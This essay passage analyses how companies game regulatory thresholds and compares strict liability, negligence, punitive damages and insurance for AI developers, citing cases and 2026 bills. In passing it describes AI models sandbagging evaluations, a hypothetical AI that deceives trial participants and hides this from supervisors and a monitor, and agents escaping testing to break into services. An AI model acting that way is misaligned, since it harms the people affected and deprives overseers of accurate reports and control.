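*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compared banks' estimates of loan default rates with actual default rates. Banks moved their loans to model-based regulation in stages, which allowed a comparison of loans under the old and new systems at the same bank and time. The estimates that banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Loans under the new system had lower estimated default rates than loans under the old one, but higher actual default rates.

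Both groups of loans went through the same financial crisis, so the unexpectedly high number of defaults is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But banks didn't choose at random which loans to move first, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't observe.

The banks charged higher interest rates on loans under the new system, even though their official estimates implied that these loans were safer. This is the best evidence that the banks knew their estimates understated the risk. The people who set prices seem to have had a more realistic view of it than the one the banks gave their supervisor. Later work by the same researchers found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain.

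In this case, the capital requirement rises gradually with the estimated risk, so there is no cutoff for the estimates to bunch below. A regulator who looked only for bunching would have missed the problem.

### England's four-hour emergency target

Hospitals in England had a similar incentive to game their figures, but the results were much better. From 2004, the government expected them to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival at an emergency department, and it lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Hospitals recorded the times themselves, and missing the target could bring penalties and trouble for managers.

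An unusually large number of patients left the department in the last few minutes before the four-hour limit, and relatively few left just after. Doctors could end a patient's measured wait by admitting them to a ward, and they made some of these decisions more to meet the limit than for medical reasons.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated how waiting times would have been distributed without the target and compared that with the actual distribution. Patients affected by the target waited about 20 minutes less on average. Doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them, which cost money. Their 30-day mortality was about 14% lower.

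The economists concluded that shorter waits were a more likely cause of the fall in deaths than extra admissions, after comparing more and less severely ill patients, and busier and quieter hospitals. Their estimate is less secure than one from a randomised trial, because every English emergency department had the target, leaving no comparison group, and because the result depends on how well they reconstructed the missing waiting times.

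Still, the study is good evidence that bunching can mean a rule is working. To get a patient out within four hours, a hospital usually had to treat or move that patient sooner, and the target was meant to speed up care. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor could make a plant appear compliant by writing down a different number.

### When gaming is likely

Companies have the most opportunity to game a threshold when they do the measuring themselves or choose who does it. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where the same audit firms behaved differently when someone other than the company chose and paid them. An outside auditor whom the company can replace may offer little more protection than the company's own staff. Boeing couldn't replace its regulator, the FAA, but the FAA relied on Boeing to explain its software.

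A sharp cutoff makes gaming most tempting near the limit, as in the earlier invented example, and it tends to leave evidence because reported results bunch just inside the limit. But the German banks underestimated risk without a sharp cutoff, so regulators can't eliminate gaming just by replacing cutoffs with gradual requirements.

Penalties for crossing a threshold can push companies either to comply or to falsify their reports. Gujarat's regulator was already cutting off power and water to plants before the experiment, and the main result was false reports. When auditors began to report more accurately, the same penalties gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up. Raising the penalties without improving the measurements might instead have made lenient auditors more valuable to them.

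Checks deter cheating only if the company can't predict or control them. Volkswagen could prepare for the official test because the procedure was public, but a study of only three vehicles on the road exposed the cheating. The inspectors in Gujarat repeated only one in five readings, but neither the plant nor the auditor knew which ones.

The emergency target seems to have saved lives even though it had a sharp cutoff, penalties and hospitals that kept their own records. These conditions make organisations likely to try to get their results just inside a threshold. Whether that is harmful depends on the easiest way to do it. If improving the measured result usually requires reducing the danger, the benefit outweighs the harm from a little bunching. But a company has much less reason to reduce the danger if it can improve the result by changing the test, the report or the description of its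 product.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Gaming a threshold for dangerous AI capabilities would be harder to prove than Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Anyone can buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust emissions on the road. The emissions don't depend on who measures them, and a reading of 40 times the limit is hard to explain away. There is no agreed way to measure dangerous AI capabilities. If an independent evaluator gets a higher score than the developer did, the evaluator may just be better at eliciting the model's capabilities, so the difference wouldn't prove that the developer had tested weakly on purpose.

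An AI evaluator also needs more cooperation from the company. The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, but outsiders who want to find out what a model can do without its safeguards usually need a version that the public can't buy, and often the developer's help in running it. Gujarat's inspectors could repeat the same measurement at the same place, typically about ten days later, whereas a developer may have changed its model or the software around it by the time an evaluator arrives.

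Bank supervisors can eventually compare thousands of predicted defaults with actual ones, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. The German study suggests the less direct check of looking for places where a company reveals its beliefs for another purpose. For example, investigators could compare what a developer tells customers about a model's hacking skills with what it writes in its risk assessment. This could expose a contradiction, though not a mistake that everyone at the company shared.

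Boeing is probably the closest of these cases to AI. The FAA had to judge a complicated new system that Boeing understood better than the regulator did. Repeating the official tests might not have helped, because the FAA needed to know how MCAS behaved when a sensor failed and how long pilots took to respond. Boeing already had some of that information in its files. When there is no reliable way to measure a risk, access to test logs, internal messages and engineers may be more useful to a regulator than a second test result.

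Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, and their emails and meetings left evidence that investigators could find. An AI model might instead sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, without anyone at the company having asked it to. Investigators would then find no decision to cheat in the company's records.

The most important difference between these industries and AI may be who sets the threshold. Volkswagen couldn't change the American limit on nitrogen oxides, so once it decided to sell diesel cars that didn't meet the limit, it had to deceive the regulator. An AI developer can usually rewrite its own framework, as xAI did when it removed its numerical limit on dishonesty. A company that can lawfully change its threshold has much less need to lie about whether a model exceeds it, so the lack of a proven fraud among AI developers is weak evidence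 that they resist the pressure to game thresholds.

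## The case for strict liability

An AI developer can change its own safety framework, but not the law on who pays for an accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that this law should be the main way to control the risk from AI. He argues that developers take too many risks because most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call this a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it.

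Weil thinks a tax works best for carbon dioxide, because each tonne adds about the same amount to the risk and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. A government would struggle to set a similar tax on AI, because nobody can work out how much danger one training run adds. But when a model does cause harm, investigators will often be able to trace it to that model and its developer.

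### Why a low score wouldn't help

Suppose the invented developer, whose model is slightly over its threshold, would save $8 billion by releasing the model without declaring the crossing, and that doing so would add a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, the release adds $10 billion to its expected costs. It would lose $2 billion on average, so it does better by holding back.

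The amount the developer expects to pay doesn't depend on the test score. Weak testing lowers the score without making the model safer, so the developer still expects to pay $10 billion. A developer that fools itself with weak tests now hurts itself, because it overlooks a cost it will have to bear. A model just under the cutoff also costs its developer almost as much as one just over it, so the developer gains little by getting a model just under the cutoff.

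Full liability would also change the race between two developers. A developer would expect to pay $10 billion, more than the $8 billion needed to make holding back alone worthwhile in the earlier two-company example.

### What a victim has to prove under negligence

Developers can already be liable for negligence. Under Learned Hand's test, releasing the model in the example looks negligent, because withholding it costs $8 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm. If courts applied the test to that decision, negligence liability would deter the developer as effectively as strict liability does.

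But courts usually require the victim to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's law review article. Under current law, not building or releasing the system doesn't count as such a step.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil illustrates the limits of negligence law with a road accident. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, Weil thinks a developer that had done the usual safety training and testing would probably escape liability if a criminal got past its model's protections and used it to run an enormous scam, even if the company's engineers knew that the protections would fail.

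A negligence claim might work better against a developer that games its own threshold. If the company promised a full round of tests and ran only half, the victim can point to the tests it skipped, but first has to find out about them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies. "Impossible" is too strong, because lawsuits let victims demand internal documents. But the lawsuit has to reach that stage first, and the victim then has to persuade a jury about highly technical decisions.

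Weil also thinks negligence gives developers too little reason to invent better safeguards. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on an unproven method that would halve the chance of the accident. The method would save the developer $5 billion under full strict liability, but it might save nothing under negligence, because a court would expect the developer to use only established methods.

In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic preferred a standard close to negligence. It proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and that shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so a company could follow every best practice and still run an unacceptable risk.

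### Abnormally dangerous activities

Blasting falls under strict liability because American courts consider it "abnormally dangerous", or ultrahazardous. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon, and it must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. The defendant is strictly liable only for harm that comes from whatever makes the activity so dangerous. For example, a blasting company is strictly liable for injuries from flying rock, but not for injuries to a pedestrian who trips over one of its cables.

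Developers would find it hard to argue that the risk from advanced AI is unforeseeable. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Developers would also have trouble showing that reasonable care removes the danger, because their own researchers describe AI safety as an unsolved problem.

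Whether the activity is uncommon depends on how the court describes it. Many people use AI models, but only a few companies train the most capable ones. Weil's proposal concerns training and releasing these models, which is closer to blasting than to driving because so few companies do it.

The phrase about everyone taking reasonable care could give developers a defense. A criminal who uses a model to attack a power station isn't taking reasonable care, so a developer could argue that the danger comes from the criminal and not from the activity itself. This argument is much weaker when the model attacks someone without being told to.

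Keith Porcaro (2026) made the case for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, written after the accidental breach of Hugging Face. He reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into at least four services by late July, and that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. He argues that protections on these models will always be imperfect, because they are complex, unpredictable and able to take almost any instruction. Strict liability would also spare juries from studying the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Under his version, a victim could recover the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the customer using it.

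Porcaro concedes that a court might disagree. Judges have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury or property damage, while the OpenAI breaches mostly exposed data, apparently the answers to a hacking test. An attack that disabled a hospital's equipment would fit the doctrine much better. He thinks courts or state legislatures could extend it to cover data theft and financial loss.

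Legislation can also influence developers' decisions sooner than the courts can, because those decisions depend on what developers expect to pay, and courts can't announce in advance how they will rule. Lawmakers have legislated early before, imposing strict liability on aviation when flying was new and dangerous, as the law professor Bryan Choi notes in *Product liability*, an October 2026 editorial in DT Next.

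### When the company can't pay

The example so far assumes that the developer could pay $1 trillion. If it has only $100 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so a 1% chance of the accident costs it $1 billion in expectation. Releasing the model saves it $8 billion, for an expected gain of $7 billion. The remaining $9 billion of expected harm falls on the victims.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. In the example, strict liability deters the developer only if it has more than $800 billion that a court could take. Once the damage exceeds its assets, the developer would also pay no more for a worse catastrophe. A safeguard that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would be worth $8 billion to the public, but would save the developer nothing if it had assets of $200 billion or less.

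A company in this position might be more careful under negligence. Suppose a well-known safeguard costs $700 million and halves the chance of the accident. Under strict liability, buying it would cut the developer's expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, saving less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, buying it would remove the liability and save the full $1 billion. Negligence has this advantage only if a court would require the safeguard and the victim could prove that it was missing. But strict liability isn't automatically stronger when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets.

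Weil accepts the problem and treats it as the main weakness of existing law. Compensation can deter risks that a company or its insurer could pay for, but it is not enough to deter the largest ones.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

His main proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would order the developer to pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

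Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion in expected harm. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

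However, $2 billion covers the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the system had a 20% chance of causing one, the company would expect to pay only $400 million, and the court would have to award $10 billion to raise the expected payment to $2 billion.

The same adjustment works for the developer with $100 billion in assets, whose expected liability is $9 billion too low. If releasing the model has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, a $45 billion award for a near miss would add the missing $9 billion. That award is enormous, but the company could pay it. The developer already expects to pay $1 billion for the catastrophe, so it now faces the full $10 billion in expected liability and does not release the model.

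Punitive damages stop working if near misses are rare. If the chance of a near miss were 5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company owns. In the example, the chance must be at least 9% for punitive damages to restore the full amount, which means at least nine near misses for every catastrophe. Weil similarly writes that punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times what a company could pay for if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for each catastrophe, but that they probably won't deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten.

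Weil wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare. The breaches of 2026 support that view for hacking, but they are much weaker evidence about other dangers. There might be no smaller incident before a model helped someone build a biological weapon.

Large awards could also lead companies to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Cutting the chance of a near miss from 20% to 10% would save the developer an expected $4.5 billion, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1%. Weil acknowledges this danger and would limit punitive damages to cases where the cheapest ways to prevent the near miss would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That condition is right in principle, but the jury would have to judge the effects of safety measures that nobody took.

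The jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe. If it put the chance in the drug trial at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict their rules should be, and have to make it before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

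American law is a bigger obstacle. Victims could rarely prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages normally require. Weil adds in his summary that there is no precedent for his way of basing such awards on harm that never happened, and that courts couldn't easily relax the rules for AI alone. A legislature could change both rules.

It couldn't change the Constitution. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. The award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the participants would receive $90 million in total instead of $2 billion. A court could award $45 billion in the other example only if the incident did $5 billion of damage, which is too much to count as a near miss.

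The Court has allowed exceptions, as in TXO v. Alliance (1993), where it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Almost all the harm in the catastrophes Weil imagines would be to people outside the case. Unless the Court changes course, punitive damages will probably be far too small to solve the judgment-proof problem.

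### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or release powerful models, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't train or release the model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough money from investors to cover the risk without insurance.

This brings in an insurer, which is probably more cautious about the product than the developer is. It also makes the developer pay for some of the risk immediately, through the premium. Both effects would help if the developer's leaders underestimate the danger or expect to avoid a lawsuit.

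But insurance can't supply the missing $9 billion on its own. A policy would have to pay up to $900 billion beyond the developer's own assets, and Weil accepts that no plausible policy would cover a catastrophe of that size. A policy that paid $50 billion would add only about $500 million to the expected cost.

Insurance could do more if courts also awarded punitive damages for near misses, because these payments would be smaller and more frequent than payments for catastrophes, and premiums would reflect them. But some states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so legislators would also have to change that rule.

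Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, an insurer would want accurate tests, because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. But if the required cover rises with measured capability, a developer benefits from a low score, and one that ran its own tests would face the same temptation as the German banks. Compulsory insurance therefore works best if the insurer runs the tests or chooses who does.

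### The nuclear model

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who favor a smaller role for liability than Weil does, suggested the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model for AI. This 1957 law requires the owners of American nuclear power plants to buy insurance and caps what they owe for an accident. If the damage exceeds one plant's insurance, every reactor owner pays into a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together come to roughly $16 billion, and the public bears the risk of any harm beyond the cap.

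Victims are better off with a guaranteed fund than with a claim against a bankrupt company. But the cap weakens deterrence in the same way as the judgment-proof problem, because the developer would not have to pay for harm above the limit. If its liability stopped at $100 billion, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for releasing the model, however much money it had.

The shared fund wouldn't fix this. Every developer would contribute after an accident, no matter who caused it, so the fund would mostly increase the loss that companies share. In the earlier race, a shared loss never made it worthwhile for a developer to hold back alone. But the fund would give developers a good reason to watch each other's safety, which could help them hold back together.

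Weil wants AI developers and their insurers to carry the risk of the worst accidents instead of passing it to the public. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because nobody can yet write rules that would make an extremely capable AI system safe. Engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, so regulators can write rules that prevent most accidents, and the liability system can concentrate on compensation.

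### The bills in late 2026

Many people now want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, but far fewer have endorsed strict liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also support legal responsibility (*深刻さを増すハッキング*, a report in the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai). Courts haven't fully tested how existing laws apply to AI (McCabe, *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*).

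After further incidents with rogue agents, Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability itself was gaining support by October. The proposal closest to Weil's is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts wouldn't have to decide whether these activities qualify.

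Under the model bill, developers would pay for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would apply to companies that had used more than about 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, a threshold each state could change. Every frontier developer that contributed to the AI model would be liable for the whole amount and could then seek a share from the others. Developers that release a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that merely use a model would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to make them pay the damages.

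The model bill wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because it doesn't require insurance or provide punitive damages for near misses. It imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm, so existing law would still govern most of the smaller accidents that Weil wants to use as warnings. Making several developers liable would give victims more money to claim, but Weil estimates in a summary of his article that this would raise the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten. No state is known to have introduced the bill.

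Two proposals in the US Senate would apply a narrower form of strict liability, under which the victim has to show that a product was defective. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products. It has four grounds for suing, according to the legal blogger Bexis (2025): negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill would make a defect easier to prove by counting violations of safety laws as defects and letting courts infer a defect after some incidents. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists the Democrat Dick Durbin as the bill's sponsor and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, the Democrat Peter Welch and the independent Angus King as cosponsors.

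In March 2026, Blackburn also published her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. It combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims with limits on states' power to regulate AI, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

Other bills would make it easier to sue developers without clearly imposing strict liability. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. This standard, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, depends on fault. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

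New Jersey's A5607 is stricter than any of these in one respect, because it would make chatbot providers pay for any injury to a user even if they took all reasonable care. But it protects only users, so it wouldn't help a company or hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent. The bill follows a model from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. One committee approved it on 19 October, but neither house had passed it by November, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

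In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would protect frontier developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause catastrophic harm. Such harm includes the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, proposes the strictest liability at almost the same level of harm.

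Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump still opposes new AI rules and can veto a bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), states may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. Any federal bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

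## The case for giving liability a smaller role

Most of these bills would make it easier to sue AI developers. Some scholars agree that careless developers should pay for the harm they cause, but think lawsuits should play a supporting role.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, want tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, to serve as a stopgap until the United States has proper rules for AI developers. They would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to, but they would keep lawsuits as a backup even under good regulation. Judges can deal with a new technology case by case while an agency is still updating its rules, and a company that wins over one agency still has to face courts in fifty states. A developer can also be negligent while following every regulation, which gives it a reason to do more than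 the regulations require.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, trusts the courts less. He proposes that private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers but also calls for urgent regulation. Two years earlier, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed government rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged yet, but he now thinks they are emerging.

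His main objection to strict liability is that a developer earns only part of the value its model creates, but would have to pay for all the harm. Suppose that answering a question about safe doses of a medicine earns the developer 1 cent and is worth 10 cents to users, but causes 3 cents of expected harm because a few people use the answer to hurt themselves. (These figures are invented.) Under strict liability, the developer loses 2 cents per answer, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

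Weil would deal with this by subsidising beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would still leave the developer losing 2 cents per answer. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which it probably couldn't manage.

The objection is weaker if strict liability covers only very dangerous capabilities, as some of its supporters propose. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could say which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid unaided presumably would, but a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, is harder to classify. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, and courts already weigh risk under negligence. The Future of Life Institute's model bill partly avoids the problem by defining the harm instead of the capability.

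Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that courts can't treat releasing a model as negligent in itself. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. But a model that helps millions of people and carries a small risk of catastrophe is a much harder case than a drug that is too harmful for anyone, and no court has decided it.

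He would change negligence law in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, even if the damage is only financial or emotional. At present, a person defrauded by a negligently built sales agent may have nobody to sue. Second, if a model plainly malfunctions, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would ease the "impossible burden" that the Future of Life Institute complains about.

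Negligence also covers more situations than the product liability that the AI LEAD Act would extend to AI. Product liability applies to things a company sells or distributes, so it wouldn't apply to a model that escapes during internal testing, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

### Ball's certification proposal

Ball accepts that a developer should probably pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model. Nobody can sue the phone company when a criminal uses a phone to commit fraud, and he thinks AI will become as basic to the economy. Courts normally limit liability to foreseeable harm, but people can misuse general intelligence in so many ways that this limit might exclude very little.

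Under his proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license private standard-setting bodies. Developers could choose to join a body, which would audit them every year against its safety and security standards. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the standards.

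Ball wants several bodies to compete, so that they try different methods and keep costs down. But developers might choose the most lenient body, as factories in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid a disreputable body, but only if they expect the commission to act. A similar threat didn't stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports.

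In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that AI developers and business customers could instead divide the risk by contract, in exchange for protection from tort suits. A reader objects that the victim of an AI system is often a bystander who never signed a contract. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for bystanders, who would still have no say in the terms. He concedes that contracts wouldn't suit catastrophes.

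### How liability can punish knowledge

In the earlier example of strict liability, the developer saved nothing by testing weakly, because it had to pay for the harm whatever its tests found. Under negligence, what a developer pays often depends on what it knew, so weak testing can save it money. Ramakrishnan thinks this discourages developers from investigating danger.

A developer that tests its model thoroughly and records a danger creates evidence that the model could cause that harm and that the company knew about the danger. If it releases the model anyway, a jury might add punitive damages. The same records can help the developer. When a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide in 2025, the company cited its testing as proof that it had taken reasonable care, while the family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week.

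Liability can give developers another reason for weak elicitation, because a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold is especially useful to a victim who sues. The victim of an attack by Astra, for example, could show a jury OpenAI's public declaration that the model was Critical. OpenAI wouldn't have made that declaration if its testers had tried less hard and found nothing.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model has a 4% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. Releasing the model untested then causes $100 million of expected harm. A $10 million test would reveal the flaw, and removing it would cost another $150 million. Testing the model and removing any flaw therefore costs $85 million on average, which is $15 million less than the expected harm. (All these figures are invented.)

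The table shows what the developer expects to pay. Under negligence, the assumed chance that a court blames the developer for skipping the test is 30%.

| Rule | Can victims prove that the model caused the harm? | Skip the test | Test and remove any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Always | $100 million | $85 million |
| Strict liability | Half the time | $50 million | $85 million |
| Negligence | Always | $30 million | $85 million |
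| Negligence | Half the time | $15 million | $85 million |

The developer saves money by testing only in the first row. Strict liability gives it a stronger reason to test than negligence does, but the developer saves money by not looking for the flaw if victims have less than an 85% chance of proving that the model caused the harm.

Strict liability also does little to encourage a developer to test for a flaw it can't afford to remove. Suppose removing the flaw would cost $500 million, and a jury would double the damages if the developer knew about it. Even if victims can always prove the cause, a developer that tests the model and releases it anyway expects to pay $210 million, compared with $100 million if it never tests. Karnofsky described a similar position at Anthropic, where nobody knew how to build the safeguards that a finding would require. Lawmakers could abolish punitive damages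 for such cases, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would weaken deterrence too much.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is worse than negligence in one respect. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs linking it to an attack, but one that publishes the model's weights leaves victims with much less evidence. Under negligence, a jury might blame the developer for choosing the riskier release. Under strict liability, he sees nothing to offset the advantage of being hard to trace. This is a little too strong, because a riskier release could also lead to more attacks, and victims would trace some of them.

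Companies in any industry have an incentive to avoid learning about the risks of their products, but regulators can order car and chemical makers to run tests. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to test, even though the public depends on them to discover what their models can do.

### Rewarding developers that test

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, treat doing so as evidence of reasonable care, or apply strict liability to certain risks.

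A legal duty to test would help because courts treat the violation of a safety law as strong, and sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence. In the example, the chance that a court blames the developer for skipping the test might rise from 30% to nearly 100%. The developer would then test, provided victims could prove the cause. But the duty doesn't guarantee a good test, because a developer could run every required test with weak elicitation and still have a clean record to show the jury.

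To deal with this, Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a lawsuit and either didn't take reasonable steps to discover the harm or didn't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the directors of a company that hadn't hired evaluators could be personally liable. In the example, if victims can always prove the cause, a developer that skipped the test would have to owe about 2.8 times the loss for testing to be cheaper. Because these penalties depend on a successful lawsuit, Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough without regulation.

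Another option is evidentiary privilege, a rule that keeps certain records out of court. US federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence in damages suits, and it protects much of what hospitals report to patient safety organisations. A similar rule for AI tests would let staff write frankly about dangers. But victims suing for negligence need internal records to prove fault. Without those records, a developer that ignored an alarming result might look no worse in court than one that had never run the test.

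Privilege therefore fits better with strict liability, under which victims don't need to prove what the developer knew. Lawmakers could protect the risk assessments but not the logs that show whether a model was involved in an attack. Regulators would still need access to everything, because developers could game thresholds much more easily if they could also hide test results from regulators.

A safe harbour, such as the one Ball proposes, protects a developer from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. It can remove the penalty for knowing about a flaw, but the benefit depends on those conditions. If the certifier in the example requires the developer to test for the flaw but not to fix it, the developer can find the flaw, leave it unfixed and keep its protection, unless a court finds that leaving it was reckless or grossly negligent.

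If the certifier requires both, certification costs the developer $85 million on average. Without certification, the developer would expect to pay only $15 million or $30 million in damages under negligence, so it has little reason to join. Legal fees and the fear of an unusually large verdict would make joining more attractive, but developers would join a voluntary safe harbour only if meeting its requirements cost no more than about what they would pay to avoid lawsuits. Ball's system may therefore need a stronger threat of liability than he would like.

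Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies would stop improving their safety practices once they qualified for protection, while the science was still young. Competition between Ball's private bodies might keep the standards improving, but it might also weaken them.

### When a promise becomes the legal standard

A developer's safety framework can help a jury decide what reasonable care requires. If most leading developers promise to run a certain test, a victim's lawyer can argue that the test is normal practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. The lawyer can also point out that the defendant broke its own promise. In California, breaking that promise may also violate the state's transparency law, SB 53, though courts haven't settled how that would affect a victim's claim.

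Court review could make voluntary promises more serious. If OpenAI's framework promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a court could ask an outside expert whether they did.

Holding developers liable for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises twenty tests and runs fifteen, while another promises five and runs all five. The first developer has been more careful, but its broken promise could look worse to a jury. Its lawyers may advise it to promise fewer tests next time, or to use phrases like xAI's "may utilize". It could also put its ambitious goals in a separate, non-binding document. Anthropic already has a thinner document for legal compliance alongside its main policy.

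Courts can reduce this temptation by refusing to treat a company's own rules as the legal standard. In Wal-Mart v. Wright (2002), a case about a customer who slipped on a puddle, Indiana's highest court held that jurors shouldn't judge the store by its safety manual, because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. A similar approach to AI would protect developers that make ambitious promises, but it would also make those promises harder for victims to use in court.

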